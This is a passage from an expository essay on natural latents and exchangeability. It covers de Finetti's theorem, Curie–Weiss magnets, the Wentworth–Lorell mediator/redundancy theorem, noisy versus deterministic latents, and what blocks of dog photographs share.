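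This holds only for blocks that are small compared with the whole magnet. If we split all the spins into two halves, the sums of the halves have a correlation of 1/3 however large n is, because the field's influence on a half is about as large as the half's own random variation. The halves therefore share about 0.085 bits of information. In a grid, we can reduce the shared information by choosing blocks that are further apart. In the Curie–Weiss magnet all blocks are equally close, so we can reduce it only by choosing smaller ones. This is why the bounds for finite exchangeable sequences require the number of samples under study to be small compared with the total.

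At β = 1.2, below the critical temperature, the field is close to either 0.66 or −0.66, with equal probability. Two spins have a correlation of 0.43. Each spin agrees with the consensus direction 83% of the time, but the majority of 21 spins is wrong only about once in 4,300 cases. The latent over small blocks is the consensus direction, as in the cold grid.

At the critical temperature, where β = 1, the field's typical size shrinks only as n^(−1/4). For 10,000 spins it is about 0.11, five times its size at β = 0.5. The phase transition is therefore visible in the latent alone, without defining a distance between spins.

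### Spins that repel

If β is negative, configurations with equal numbers of up and down spins are the most probable. The probabilities still depend only on S, so the spins are still exchangeable, but the derivation fails. The square root in a = S√(β/n) is imaginary, and so is the field. The integral still gives the right total, but the "probabilities" of the spins given the field are complex numbers.

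No other derivation can produce a mixture either. For n independent fair coins with values ±1, the average of S² is n. Repulsion makes large values of S² less probable, so the average falls below n. The average also equals n + n(n − 1)c, where c is the correlation between two spins, so c must be negative, which is impossible in a mixture of i.i.d. sequences.

Liggett and colleagues have a more general argument, which also covers a magnet in an external field. Suppose there were a mixture, and let W be the random probability that a spin points up. Hölder's inequality says that

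E[Wᵏ(1 − W)ⁿ⁻ᵏ] ≤ (E[Wⁿ])^(k/n) × (E[(1 − W)ⁿ])^(1 − k/n).

The left side is the probability of any particular configuration with k spins up. Without an external field, both averages on the right equal the probability that all spins point up, so in a mixture no configuration can be more probable than all-up. In the repelling magnet, all-up and all-down are the least probable configurations.

Weak repulsion does allow a long exchangeable sequence, but not an infinite one. A theorem by Liggett and colleagues implies that, without an external field, a fixed number of spins with a small negative interaction strength J = β/n between each pair can be extended to an exchangeable sequence of up to about 1/|J| spins, or about 1,000 when J = −0.001. This fits the earlier limit that N exchangeable variables can't have a correlation below −1/(N − 1).

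Like the urn with two balls, the repelling magnet has a mixture with some negative weights, and such a mixture doesn't provide a latent. Kerns and Székely use such mixtures to derive the statistics of fermions, which cannot share a state, from classical independent particles.

Attraction alone doesn't guarantee a mixture either. Liggett and colleagues add a term J₃S³/6 to the exponent, which makes spins interact in threes. If J₃ is positive, the system still counts as ferromagnetic (attracting) by a standard definition. With three spins, J₃ = 0.6 and no other interaction, the third spin points up with probability 93% if the other two point down, but with probability 55% if one points up and one down. In a mixture of coins, replacing a tail with a head can never make the next head less probable, so these spins aren't a mixture.

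Datasets can have the same defect. If someone collects exactly 500 pictures of cats and 500 of dogs and shuffles them, the labels behave like spins with unlimited repulsion. They are exchangeable, but each cat makes every other picture slightly less likely to be a cat, so any two labels have a correlation of −1/999. The effect is negligible for a few pictures but large over all 1,000, because the first 999 labels determine the last.

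The premise about exchangeability is therefore exact only for samples that could be part of an infinite exchangeable sequence. For other samples, it holds approximately, and only for a small part of the dataset.

### Summaries that no finite set of parts can change

The cold grid and the sequence of coin flips both have large-scale properties that stay the same when finitely many spins or flips are changed, and this doesn't depend on distance. In *Infinite-Volume Gibbs Measures*, a chapter of their book, Friedli and Velenik (2017) discuss *macroscopic events*, which depend on an infinite grid as a whole. An example is the event that the average spin over larger and larger boxes keeps returning above some fixed positive value. Flipping a million spins doesn't change whether this happens, because a million spins are a vanishing share of a large enough box. Likewise, changing finitely many coin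 flips doesn't change the long-run proportion of heads.

An observer may need to know such facts. In a cold Ising model in two or more dimensions with no external field, the probability that a given spin points up depends on the temperature, the interaction and the macroscopic state of the system, for example mostly up or mostly down. If nothing at the boundary favours either direction, the equilibrium state is an equal mixture of the two. Every equilibrium state of such a system is a mixture of *extremal* states, which are not themselves mixtures and in which every macroscopic event has probability 0 or 1.

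This is close in form to de Finetti's theorem, with extremal states in place of i.i.d. sequences and the macroscopic state in place of the coin's bias. The symmetries behind the two results are also related, and Aaronson and Nakada (2005) compare them in *Exchangeable, Gibbs and Equilibrium Measures for Markov Subshifts*. Both concern pairs of configurations that differ at only finitely many sites. Exchangeability makes two such configurations equally probable if one is a reordering of the other. In an equilibrium state, the difference in energy between two such configurations determines the ratio of their probabilities.

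In both settings, the summary is whatever we can still determine after dropping any finite set of parts. Weak redundancy is a less strict version of this condition.

Coin flips are exactly independent once the summary is known. In the mostly-up state of a grid, neighbouring spins are still correlated, and the correlation fades only with distance. The macroscopic state is therefore enough to mediate between samples, but it mediates between parts of the grid only when they are far apart.

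A grid with local interactions and an exchangeable magnet are two ends of a continuous range. Physicists move from the first to the second by letting each spin interact with spins at greater and greater distances, while weakening each interaction so that the total stays the same. As the interactions reach further, the distances between interacting spins matter less, and in the limit the system behaves like one without distance. Friedli and Velenik use this method, the *Kac limit*, to justify the classical theory of how a vapour condenses.

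### Parts that differ in kind

One objection to exchangeability is that it is a stronger condition than the theory needs. Mediation requires the parts to be independent given the latent, but they don't need to have the same distribution.

Suppose a machine makes coins in pairs. With equal probability, coin A lands heads 90% of the time and coin B 10%, or the other way round. Someone flips each coin 1,000 times. The two blocks of flips are independent given which coin favours heads, and either block alone is enough to identify that coin almost with certainty, so which coin favours heads is a natural latent. But the 2,000 flips are not exchangeable. The probability that A lands heads twice and B lands tails twice is 0.328, while the probability that each coin lands heads then tails is 0.0081, although both outcomes contain two heads and two tails.

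The two connected pistons and the height and colour of a flower are also parts that differ in kind. A theory that allowed only exchangeable parts would exclude them.

The extra requirement is useful, however, because an observer can judge samples exchangeable without a candidate for the latent, and de Finetti's theorem then implies that a latent exists. Checking mediation requires both a candidate and a model of how the parts depend on it. Exchangeability also means that every block of the same size depends on the latent in the same way, so a method that extracts the latent from one block works on all the others. With the pair of coins, by contrast, an observer has to know that heads from A and heads from B mean opposite things.

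Exchangeability is therefore a sufficient and convenient condition. It is a mild assumption for a shuffled collection of similar samples, but too restrictive for collections whose parts play different roles. A commenter pointed out to Wentworth that all his examples of natural latents were i.i.d. variables given the latent, or bundles of such variables. This is true of many of them, but the definition also allows other cases.

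### Dividing the world into samples

A harder objection is that how the samples are defined may still depend on distance. Even if no sample is near or far from another, someone had to decide where one sample ends and the next begins, and may have used space to do it.

The division matters because the same data can have a shared latent under one division and none under another. Let μ be a hidden quantity and let X₁ = μ + e₁ and X₂ = μ + e₂ be two measurements of it, where μ and the two errors are independent normal variables with variance 1. The measurements have a correlation of 0.5 and share about 0.21 bits. Now describe the same data by

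U = (X₁ + X₂)/√2 and V = (X₁ − X₂)/√2.

U and V determine X₁ and X₂, so the rotation loses no information. But U and V are independent, with all the evidence about μ in U and only error in V. An observer who uses X₁ and X₂ and one who uses U and V make identical predictions, yet only the first has any reason to posit a latent variable linking the two parts. With n measurements, a similar rotation puts all the evidence about μ into one variable and leaves none in the other n − 1.

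Wentworth has replied to the general form of this objection that the universe's local and causal structure strongly favours one way of dividing it up. He argues that it makes no sense to use variables that "rotate together" the states of five patches of space far from one another, because an agent wouldn't normally sense those patches rotated together. Observers can still describe each patch in their own way without changing what the patches share.

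His critics answered that reasonable descriptions are not always local. Physicists often replace the positions of many particles by their centre of mass and the displacement of each particle from it. For two particles, this is the change from X₁ and X₂ to U and V, apart from the scale. The critics also noted that many small local changes of variables, applied one after another to overlapping neighbourhoods, can add up to a change that involves all the variables.

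Wentworth's reply is stronger for datasets in one respect, because people who share a dataset usually also share its division into files. A photograph is the light that reached one camera at one moment, and a document is what someone wrote and saved as a unit. No one would think to store the sum of two photographs in one file and their difference in another. But these units come from physical locality, and for some data they are not obvious. A long text could be one sample or a thousand passages, and passages from the same book resemble one another more than they resemble passages from other books. Exchangeability can therefore replace the distance between the parts, but the division into samples has to come from elsewhere.

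Choosing which samples belong together raises a related worry. The general properties of dogs are a latent over a set of dogs, but collecting that set seems to require already having the concept of a dog. Wentworth and Lorell compare this with clustering algorithms, which alternate between assigning points to clusters based on the clusters' current properties and recalculating those properties from the assigned points. Each step uses the other's result, but together they usually allow only a few stable solutions. Wentworth compares this to a pair of equations for two unknowns, which is circular only if one equation restates the other.

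A commenter objected that the algorithm still needs someone to choose which features to compare, such as fur, bark or genome, and that this choice may depend on knowing what dogs are like. Wentworth accepts that choosing features is a separate problem, but expects the choice to matter little because many different sets of features lead to the same clusters. That is an empirical claim, and it doesn't follow from exchangeability, because exchangeability describes samples that someone has already put in one collection.

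### Samples with a common history

The last objection is that de Finetti's theorem doesn't explain why samples share anything. Two oaks in different countries have nearly the same DNA sequence, although neither has influenced the other. Wentworth uses the DNA of a tree species to answer a doubt about his own theory, that information relevant at a distance might include only the outward appearance of things. The sequence is hidden inside the cells, and biologists had a concept of it well before they could read it. The oaks share it because both inherited it, with very little change, from a common ancestor. The path between them runs back through time to that ancestor and forward again.

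On this view, the trees are exchangeable because of their history. An observer who knows nothing of their ancestry may treat them as exchangeable and correctly infer that they share a latent variable. But the history explains why that variable exists and which other trees will share it. The theorem guarantees that the next tree shares it only if that tree belongs to the same exchangeable sequence, and an observer can't determine from the theorem whether it does.

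This isn't an objection to the mathematics, since natural latents are defined by probabilities, not causes. Two observers who agree on the probabilities can translate their concepts without agreeing on how the trees came to be alike. Physical distance has the same limitation, since two chunks of gas being far apart doesn't explain why they have the same temperature.

History does matter for choosing the parts, because relatedness acts like distance. Wentworth and Lorell note that closely related dogs may resemble each other in ways that the general properties of dogs don't account for. Most dogs are nearly unrelated, so an observer can choose sets of dogs with no close relatives between them, just as one chooses distant chunks of a magnet.

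Shuffling removes the option of keeping related samples in the same block. As an extreme case, suppose a dataset of 1,000 dogs consists of 500 pairs of identical twins in random order. The dogs are exchangeable, and the chance that any two given dogs are twins is only 1 in 999. But if we split the list into two blocks of 500, about 250 pairs will have one twin in each block. The blocks then share the individual details of those twins as well as the general properties of the species. Someone who knew the pedigrees could avoid this by putting both twins of every pair in the same block, so that the blocks shared only what dogs in general have in common.

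## Natural latents over many samples

The directing distribution of infinite blocks of exchangeable samples is an exact natural latent. For finite blocks, the size of the error depends on how precisely one states the latent and how many values it could have.

### Two infinite blocks

If the odd-numbered samples of an infinite exchangeable sequence form one block and the even-numbered samples form another, the directing distribution Q is an exact natural latent over the two blocks.

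Mediation holds because the samples are i.i.d. given Q. Redundancy holds because the frequencies in each block converge to Q, so an observer who sees only one block can calculate Q with certainty. In Pólya's urn, for example, if the odd-numbered draws settle at 30% red, the even-numbered draws must too. Any division of the samples into two or more infinite blocks works equally well.

Wentworth and Lorell give a general test: an exact natural latent over two parts exists if and only if the parts are independent given the value of some deterministic constraint between them. Here the constraint is that both blocks have the same long-run frequencies.

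Finite blocks of coin flips can't pass this test if the bias could be anything between 0 and 1. Any result in one block can occur when the other is all heads, so if a variable can be determined with certainty from either block, it must have the same value for every result. A variable that never changes can't explain why the blocks are correlated. This argument doesn't apply to infinite blocks, because most combinations of results have probability zero. The exact result depends on those zero probabilities, so it fails if there is even a small chance that the blocks came from different coins.

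### Any mediator determines any redundant variable

The main theorem about natural latents concerns two variables that need not be natural themselves. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of a system. Let M be a variable that mediates between them with error ε_med, so that

I(X₁; X₂ | M) ≤ ε_med.

The left side is the information that the parts still share once an observer knows M. Let R be a variable that an observer can recover from either part to within ε_red bits:

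H(R | X₁) ≤ ε_red and H(R | X₂) ≤ ε_red.

Then M determines R to within the sum of these errors:

H(R | M) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

Intuitively, both parts contain information about R, and everything the parts share passes through M, so M must contain that information too. The proof has three steps.

1. Suppose an observer knows M and then also learns X₁. Since X₁ alone leaves at most ε_red bits of uncertainty about R, the observer's uncertainty can't have been much larger than what X₁ removed: H(R | M) ≤ I(R; X₁ | M) + ε_red.
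2. The pair (R, X₂) has at least as much information in common with X₁ as R does by itself. So I(R; X₁ | M) ≤ I(R, X₂; X₁ | M).
3. The right side of this inequality equals I(X₂; X₁ | M) + I(R; X₁ | M, X₂). The first term is at most ε_med. The second can't exceed the uncertainty about R that remains after seeing X₂, which is at most ε_red.

Wentworth and Lorell prove the theorem with diagrams in which arrows show which variables depend on which. Each diagram has an error in bits, and adding up the errors gives the theorem. They begin with the diagram in which M points to X₁ and X₂, then attach a copy of R to each part, which adds an error of ε_red per copy. The two copies of R can be independent given M only if M determines R.

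A natural latent is both a mediator and a redundant variable. Because it is redundant, the theorem implies that it is a function of every other mediator, so it is the smallest summary that explains the connection between the parts. It also determines every other redundant variable because it is a mediator, so it is the largest piece of information available from each part. Two natural latents over the same parts therefore determine each other.

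The theorem also has a converse. X₁ is a mediator between X₁ and X₂, because an observer who already knows X₁ learns nothing more about X₂ by looking at X₁ again. X₂ is a mediator for the same reason. So if Alice wants her latent to be a function of whatever mediator Bob uses, it must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

For two infinite blocks of samples, all the errors are zero, so any variable that makes the blocks independent given its value must determine Q. Since Q may be continuous, with infinite entropy, it is safest to apply the theorem to yes-or-no questions, such as whether the coin's bias is above 0.5. Each question has at most one bit of entropy, and the answers for every fraction between 0 and 1 together determine the bias.

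### Two or three flips

At the other extreme, each part is a single flip. Two flips of a coin whose bias is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 share only 0.08 bits of information.

Wentworth and Lorell observe that two such flips have no latent that is natural to a good approximation, because they contain too little data to identify the bias. An "empty" latent that never changes is perfectly redundant, but it explains none of the 0.08 bits of mutual information between the flips. A copy of one flip mediates exactly, but someone who sees only the other flip still has 0.92 bits of uncertainty about it. Every other function of the two flips has redundancy errors that add up to at least 0.92 bits. Only the empty latent has a small error, and that is because the flips share so little information.

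Three flips are not much better, even with the weak form of redundancy, in which an observer has to infer the latent from two of them. The majority result is a reasonable candidate for the latent. Two flips disagree a third of the time, and then the remaining flip decides the majority, so the error is 0.33 bits. That is more than all the dependence among the three flips, which is 0.21 bits.

### Two blocks of a thousand flips

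An observer can infer much more from blocks of 1,000 flips. Wentworth and Lorell consider someone who flips a coin of uniformly distributed bias 1,000 times, takes the median, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Each median shows whether at least half the flips in its block were heads.

The two medians usually agree, because most possible biases are well away from 0.5. The flips in each block are independent given the bias, so the mediation error is zero. For the redundancy error, Wentworth and Lorell calculate how much uncertainty remains about one block's median after seeing the other block. The number of heads in a block is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1,000, and summing over all 1,001² pairs of head counts gives 0.058 bits.

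They check this with a rough estimate. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 1/√1000, or 0.03. The median is therefore uncertain only if the bias lies within about 0.03 of one half, which happens about 6% of the time. In those cases the uncertainty is about one bit, so the average uncertainty is about 0.06 bits.

By the theorem, the bias determines the median to within 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. The same bound applies to any other variable that mediates between the blocks, including any that a neural network might use to predict one block from the other. If the median is that of X₁, an observer who sees X₁ has no uncertainty about it, so one of the two redundancy errors is zero and the bound tightens to 0.058 bits. The actual uncertainty about the median given the bias is about 0.041 bits. Guessing the median from the bias gives the wrong answer about 1.3% of the time.

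The 0.058 and 0.12 bits are Wentworth and Lorell's figures. The other numbers for coins, here and below, are original calculations.

The median is redundant, but it isn't a natural latent because it accounts for only 0.94 of the 3.88 bits that two blocks of 1,000 flips share. The bias accounts for all 3.88 bits but has its own problem.

### The cost of full precision

A bias that can take any value fails strong redundancy because H(bias | X₁) is infinite for any finite block X₁. The weaker measure is I(bias; X₂ | X₁), the information a second block gives about the bias beyond what the first gives.

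After m flips, an observer's beliefs about the bias p are approximately a normal distribution with a standard deviation of

s = √(p(1 − p)/m).

The entropy of a normal distribution with standard deviation s is log₂(s√(2πe)). Doubling the number of flips divides s by √2, so the entropy falls by log₂ √2, which is half a bit. This reduction is the same for any block size, so a second million flips adds as much information to the first million as a second thousand adds to the first thousand.

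A block of m flips provides about ½ log₂ m − 0.6 bits of information about a uniformly distributed bias. The table compares the error with the information that the two blocks share. Because the two blocks are independent given the bias, this shared information equals the information one block provides about the bias minus the further information the second block adds.

| Flips in each block | Bits shared by the blocks | Bits that a second block adds about the bias |
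|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 2.25 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 3.88 | 0.50 |
| 1,000,000 | 8.86 | 0.50 |

As blocks get larger, the error shrinks relative to what the bias explains, but the error in bits does not fall to zero. The same argument applies to any quantity that the probabilities depend on smoothly, and each such quantity adds half a bit of error. A six-sided die has five independent probabilities, so its error approaches 2.5 bits.

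This is consistent with the exact result for infinite blocks, because an infinite block settles every digit of the bias. With finite blocks, the half bit always concerns the finest digits that the blocks can resolve. More flips settle those digits but make finer ones resolvable, and the new ones are just as uncertain.

An obvious solution is to round the bias. *Approximately Deterministic Natural Latents* describes a die's bias "to reasonable precision" as a natural latent over two blocks of 1,000 rolls. With rounding, the redundancy error shrinks toward zero as the blocks grow. If we round a coin's bias to the nearest tenth, the uncertainty about the rounded value after seeing one block is 0.33 bits for 1,000 flips, 0.10 bits for 10,000 and 0.01 bits for a million. The uncertainty arises only when the bias is close to a boundary between two rounded values, and larger blocks narrow the range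 of biases close enough to cause it.

But rounding increases the mediation error. Coins with biases of 0.56 and 0.64 both round to 0.6, yet a long block of flips is enough to tell them apart. Given the rounded bias, two blocks of 1,000 flips still share about 0.9 bits of information, and two blocks of a million share about 5.5. At any fixed precision, the redundancy error tends to zero as the blocks get longer, while the mediation error grows without limit.

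We could also choose finer steps for larger blocks. If we round the proportion of heads in one block, the best step is about five times the standard deviation s. The mediation and redundancy errors then total about 1.25 bits, again regardless of block size.

How much this matters depends on what the latent is for. The theorem requires M to mediate, but R only has to be redundant. If Alice cares about the bias to the nearest tenth, and Bob uses any latent that mediates exactly between two blocks of a million flips, his latent determines hers to within about 0.02 bits. She can be confident that his latent contains some equivalent of her rounded number, though she can't claim that her number contains everything the blocks share.

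The problem also disappears if the bias has only a few possible values. Suppose the coin is one of the two from the earlier example, one landing heads 75% of the time and the other 25%. After a block of 20 flips, an observer has about 0.03 bits of uncertainty about which coin it is, and after 100 flips, less than a millionth of a bit. Mediation is exact, so the identity of the coin is an excellent natural latent even over small blocks.

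### Why the observed frequency fails

For infinite blocks, the bias is the same as the proportion of heads. Wentworth and Lorell show that for finite blocks the observed proportion, though easy to calculate, does not work as a natural latent when the parts are single flips or die rolls. The proportion of heads in 1,000 flips gives the exact number of heads, so someone who knows it and has seen 999 of the flips can deduce the last one.

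The exact proportion of heads in 1,000 flips satisfies neither condition for a natural latent. Redundancy fails because someone who has seen 999 of the flips is as uncertain about the proportion as about the last flip, which is 0.72 bits on average if the bias is uniformly distributed. More flips don't help, because the last one remains about as hard to predict. Mediation fails because the flips are not independent given the number of heads. They are like draws without replacement from an urn, and the mediation error for 1,000 flips is 4.9 bits.

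The solution is to replace the proportion with a random draw from the observer's posterior distribution, which describes the observer's beliefs about the bias after seeing all the flips. If 612 of the 1,000 flips were heads, the draw might be 0.603 or 0.621. The draw typically differs from the observed proportion by about 0.015, whereas one flip changes the proportion by only 0.001. This random error hides the digits that would reveal an individual flip.

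The draw satisfies mediation exactly. The error for someone who has seen all but one of the flips is about 0.0007 bits, a thousandth of the error for the observed proportion.

Adding noise improves a summary because the draw has the same joint distribution with the flips as the true bias does, so it inherits all the properties of the true bias. Wentworth and Lorell define a latent by how its probabilities depend on the observed data, so they treat the true bias and the draw as the same latent. They call this step *resampling*. Resampling also removes any connection the latent had to other parts of the world, except through the flips.

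Grouping the flips into blocks doesn't make the observed proportion work as a natural latent. Someone who knows the number of heads in all 2,000 flips and sees one block of 1,000 can work out the exact number of heads in the other. Without the total, they would have about 6.1 bits of uncertainty about that number. A dataset's average is usually an excellent estimate of the latent, but a poor substitute for it at full precision. Wentworth and Lorell warn that the most subtle mistakes in using natural latents tend to come from such small differences.

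### Single samples or blocks

The theorem above needs a variable that an observer can recover from any one part. If the parts are single flips, almost no variable meets this condition. Weak redundancy requires only that an observer can recover the variable from all the flips except any one. Wentworth and Lorell proved a version of the theorem for this case, but its error bound grows with the number of parts, and they call the bound "somewhat unimpressive".

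The bound grows because each left-out sample contributes its own error. Someone who sees any 999 of 1,000 flips may be almost certain of R, but the 1,000 small uncertainties, one for each flip left out, can add up to a large total.

Weak redundancy can be misleading. For example, let R be the median of 1,000 flips of a coin known to be fair. An observer who has seen 999 flips is uncertain about the median by only 0.025 bits, because the missing flip matters only if the other 999 contain exactly 499 heads, which happens about 2.5% of the time. By this measure the median is highly redundant. But the flips are independent, so even an empty latent mediates between them, and given that latent the median still has a full bit of uncertainty, forty times the redundancy error. This is consistent with the bound, which is 1,000 × 0.025 = 25 bits.

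If we divide the same flips into two blocks of 500, the median of all 1,000 flips isn't redundant between them. Someone who has seen only one block still has 0.72 bits of uncertainty about that median.

Blocks also give much better bounds when there is a shared latent. Suppose the bias is uniformly distributed. When one flip is missing, the other 999 contain exactly 499 heads with probability 1/1000, so the error for each missing flip is about 0.001 bits. Over 1,000 flips this adds up to one bit, which is the entire entropy of the median, so the bound is useless. With two blocks of 500, the median of one block has only 0.08 bits of uncertainty given the other, and the theorem gives a bound of 0.16 bits. Doubling the number of flips reduces the bound for blocks by a factor of √2 but leaves the bound for single flips at one bit.

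Wentworth and Lorell therefore recommend dividing 1,000 die rolls into two groups of 500. With exchangeable samples, it doesn't matter which rolls go into which group. If the samples are exchangeable only as part of a finite collection, the mediation error from the finite versions of de Finetti's theorem adds to the total error.

Two blocks are enough for the theorem. With a fixed number of samples, using more blocks would only make each one smaller and less informative.

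### Noisy and deterministic latents

Research on natural latents has used two definitions, which have the same mediation condition but different redundancy conditions. A *deterministic* natural latent requires H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂) to be small, so each part nearly determines the latent. A *stochastic*, or noisy, natural latent requires only I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) and I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) to be small, so the latent may remain uncertain.

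A reader of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) suggested an everyday example. The temperature of a bathroom affects whether the mirror fogs up and whether a person has goosebumps. Suppose that the two are independent given the temperature, and that someone who has seen the mirror would learn almost nothing more about the temperature from the person's skin. The temperature is then a noisy natural latent, but not a deterministic one, because a mirror can fog up at many temperatures. If goosebumps appear at almost the same threshold as fog, then whether the temperature is in the range at which mirrors fog up is a deterministic natural latent.

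The difference matters for translation. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* explains that if Alice's latent is noisy, Bob's latent determines only a probability distribution over its values. Suppose Alice's latent for a flower is its species together with the result of a private coin toss. This latent satisfies the noisy conditions exactly, but Bob can't predict the coin toss.

The noisy version of the theorem also needs an extra assumption. Suppose Bob's latent includes a random bit, and Alice's latent records whether that bit matches the first flip of a coin. Alice's latent alone is unrelated to the flips, so it counts as redundant, but the two latents together determine the first flip. Resampling Alice's latent rules out such cases. In a post about their 2025 paper, Wentworth and Lorell call an earlier version based on noisy latents mediocre, mainly because of an "ugly and confusing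 caveat" that applied throughout.

They would like to use only deterministic latents, but this could exclude systems that have only noisy ones. So they conjectured that wherever a good noisy natural latent exists, there is also a deterministic one that is nearly as good. This is easy to prove if the errors are zero. The possible combinations of X₁ and X₂ then fall into separate groups, within which X₁ and X₂ are independent, and the label of the group is a deterministic natural latent. Any noisy natural latent consists of this label and some irrelevant noise. It is harder to show that the same holds approximately when the errors are small.

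Wentworth and Lorell offered a bounty for a proof in April 2025 and published their own that August. Their proof transformed a noisy latent into a deterministic one through a series of steps, each of which was supposed to increase the error by at most a small factor. Alfred and Jeremy set out to improve the factor but found, after about 20 hours, that one of the steps was invalid, as they describe in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026). With Lorell's help, they constructed examples in which the error of this step grew without limit. The published proof now carries a correction.

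The theorem that any mediator determines any redundant variable has its own proof, so the failure didn't affect it. But the failure left open whether the deterministic theory covers every system with a noisy natural latent.

Alfred and Jeremy still thought the conjecture was true. They searched by computer for the joint distributions for which deterministic latents do worst compared with noisy ones. With two possible values for each part, the total error of the best deterministic latent was never more than about 1.82 times that of the best noisy latent. With three values, the largest reliable ratio was about 1.79. They came close to a proof for the case in which both parts have two equally likely values.

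For a general proof, they tried to use the simplest deterministic latents, which are the empty latent and a copy of either part. A reader showed that these aren't enough. Let X₁ and X₂ be strings of two thousand random bits that share their first thousand bits and are otherwise independent. The shared bits are an exact natural latent. The empty latent leaves those thousand bits unexplained, and a copy of either string contains a thousand bits that can't be determined from the other.

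In August 2026, Lorell wrote a valid proof with the help of language models in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every logical step. Lorell proved that, for any two parts with finitely many possible values, some deterministic latent has a total error at most C times that of any noisy latent, where C is the same for every system. The proof gives C = 1771, and others have since reduced it to 96. The smallest possible C appears to be around 2, and a separate calculation gives a lower bound of 1.948.

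A computer-checked proof can still prove the wrong statement, but someone who had independently written down the conjecture confirmed that this proof also establishes their version. The proof is far too complicated for readers to see why the result is true, and Lorell hopes a smaller constant will come with a simpler argument.

The theorem concerns the sum of the three errors. A stronger version, which requires that the mediation error not increase at all, is false. For a counterexample, take two flips of a coin with uniformly distributed bias, and a latent that reveals the first flip with a probability of 1% and otherwise reveals nothing. Its mediation error is 1% smaller than that of the empty latent, and its redundancy error is only 0.009 bits. A deterministic latent can't have a smaller mediation error than the empty latent unless its redundancy error is at least 0.92 bits, a hundred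 times as much. If the first latent revealed the flip with a probability of 0.01% instead, the ratio would be ten thousand, so no constant factor is large enough.

With C = 96, a noisy latent needs a total error below about 0.001 bits to guarantee a deterministic one with a total error below 0.1 bits. This is realistic for the coin that lands heads either 75% or 25% of the time, but there the latent is already almost deterministic. If the bias could be anything between 0 and 1, the theorem doesn't help, because the noisy errors are too large. The bias itself has a total error of one bit, half a bit for each block. Blurring the bias with random noise of standard deviation s, as large as one block's uncertainty, reduces each of the three errors to 0.21 bits and the total to 0.62. This is about half the 1.25 bits that remained after the best rounding, and making the blocks larger changes neither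 figure.

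## What images of one kind of object have in common

Most everyday concepts are less tidy than the bias of a coin. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, the latent is the general properties of dogs rather than the details of any one dog. A single dog doesn't reveal these properties, because it can have three legs although dogs usually have four. Wentworth and Lorell therefore use large random sets of dogs as the parts, with 1,000 or 10,000 in each and no sorting by breed.

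Someone who is sure that every member of a population has the same value of some property can learn that value from one sample, as Rougier (2015) describes in *Exchangeability, the ‘Histogram Theorem’, and population inference*. Anyone who dissects one dog can safely conclude that dogs have lungs, but estimating the share of dogs that fear thunder takes a large set of dogs.

Many of the general properties of dogs are invisible. The typical genome of the species alone takes up about 1.2 gigabytes, far more than a person can remember. Wentworth and Lorell infer that people treat dogs as nearly independent given a latent made up of general facts about dogs, even though they know only a few of those facts. Wentworth and Lorell describe why this is useful as an open research question.

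### Four legs and grass

If the samples are photographs of dogs, the latent no longer includes the genome, which no photograph records, but it now includes everything that photographs record besides the dog. The directing distribution is now a distribution over whole images, so it fixes the long-run share of images with any given property that we could check. The latent therefore includes the shares of photographs that show a four-legged dog, have grass in the background, show the dog looking into the lens, or have the faint speckle of a cheap camera.

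As a toy example of how well blocks recover such shares, suppose that 98% of the photographs in a very large pool of dog photographs show a dog with four legs and 70% show grass, and that someone draws two blocks of 1,000 photographs at random. (In a real pool the first figure would be much lower, because many photographs show only the head.) The standard deviation of a feature's share in one block follows the same formula as the uncertainty about a coin's bias. The last column of the table gives the information one block provides about the share to an observer who at first considered every share from 0 to 100% equally likely.

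| Feature | Share in the pool | Standard deviation of the share in one block | Standard deviation of the difference between two blocks | Information from one block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four legs | 98% | 0.44 points | 0.63 points | 5.8 bits |
| Grass | 70% | 1.45 points | 2.05 points | 4.1 bits |

Both shares can be estimated from either block to within a few percentage points. The estimate for legs is slightly more accurate, but only because a share near 100% varies less from block to block. An estimate of a 2% share would be equally accurate, whatever the feature.

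A latent that left out the grass would not mediate between the blocks. Given only the share of four-legged dogs, the two blocks would still share about 3.9 bits about the grass, as two blocks of 1,000 flips do when the coin's bias is unknown. The theorem from the previous section leads to the same conclusion, because whether most of the photographs in a block contain grass is a redundant variable, and any latent that makes the blocks independent must determine it to within about 0.12 bits. The latent therefore includes both features, and a neural network that mediated between the blocks would have to encode them.

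Blocks are much worse at revealing combinations of features. Rougier's theorem bounds the error in forecasting the next sample after n samples, each with k possible values. The forecast probability of each value is its count plus one, divided by n + k. The error is at most β/2, where 1 + β is the prior probability of the most probable set of counts that one more sample could produce, divided by that of the least probable. If the observer considers none of these sets more than 20% more probable than another, no forecast is off by more than 10 percentage points.

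Rougier calls a study "under-powered" if the sample size n is below about 9k, where k is the number of possible values. For 1,000 photographs, k can be at most about 111. Six yes-or-no features have 64 combinations and seven have 128, so a block of 1,000 is too small to estimate how often each combination of seven features occurs. Twenty features have over a million combinations, and at least 99.9% of them don't appear in the block. Two blocks of photographs therefore match on many averages and simple combinations, but neither is enough to recover the full directing distribution.

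### Which properties carry over

Four legs and grass play the same role in the pool, so nothing in it supports the common view that four legs are a property of dogs and grass is a property of where people photograph them. If the two features are independent, 98% of the dogs have four legs both in the photographs with grass and in those without it. Likewise, 70% of the photographs show grass whether or not the dog has four legs.

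Seeing the distinction requires information from outside the images. Suppose half the photographs come from the countryside, where 90% show grass, and half from a city, where 50% do. In both places, 98% of the dogs have four legs. Someone who knows the sources can see that the share of photographs with grass depends on the source, while the share of four-legged dogs doesn't. Real image collections often differ in this way, but shuffling the photographs together and discarding their sources removes the evidence.

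In *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference*, the statisticians Lindley and Novick (1979) treat exchangeability as the link that allows inference from the units in the data to a further unit. Units are exchangeable only in a stated variable, and may be exchangeable in one variable but not in another. For example, an observer can judge from what they know about dogs and snow that a photograph taken in a snowfield is exchangeable with the pool in the number of legs but not in the presence of grass. The 98% then applies to the new photograph, but the 70% doesn't.

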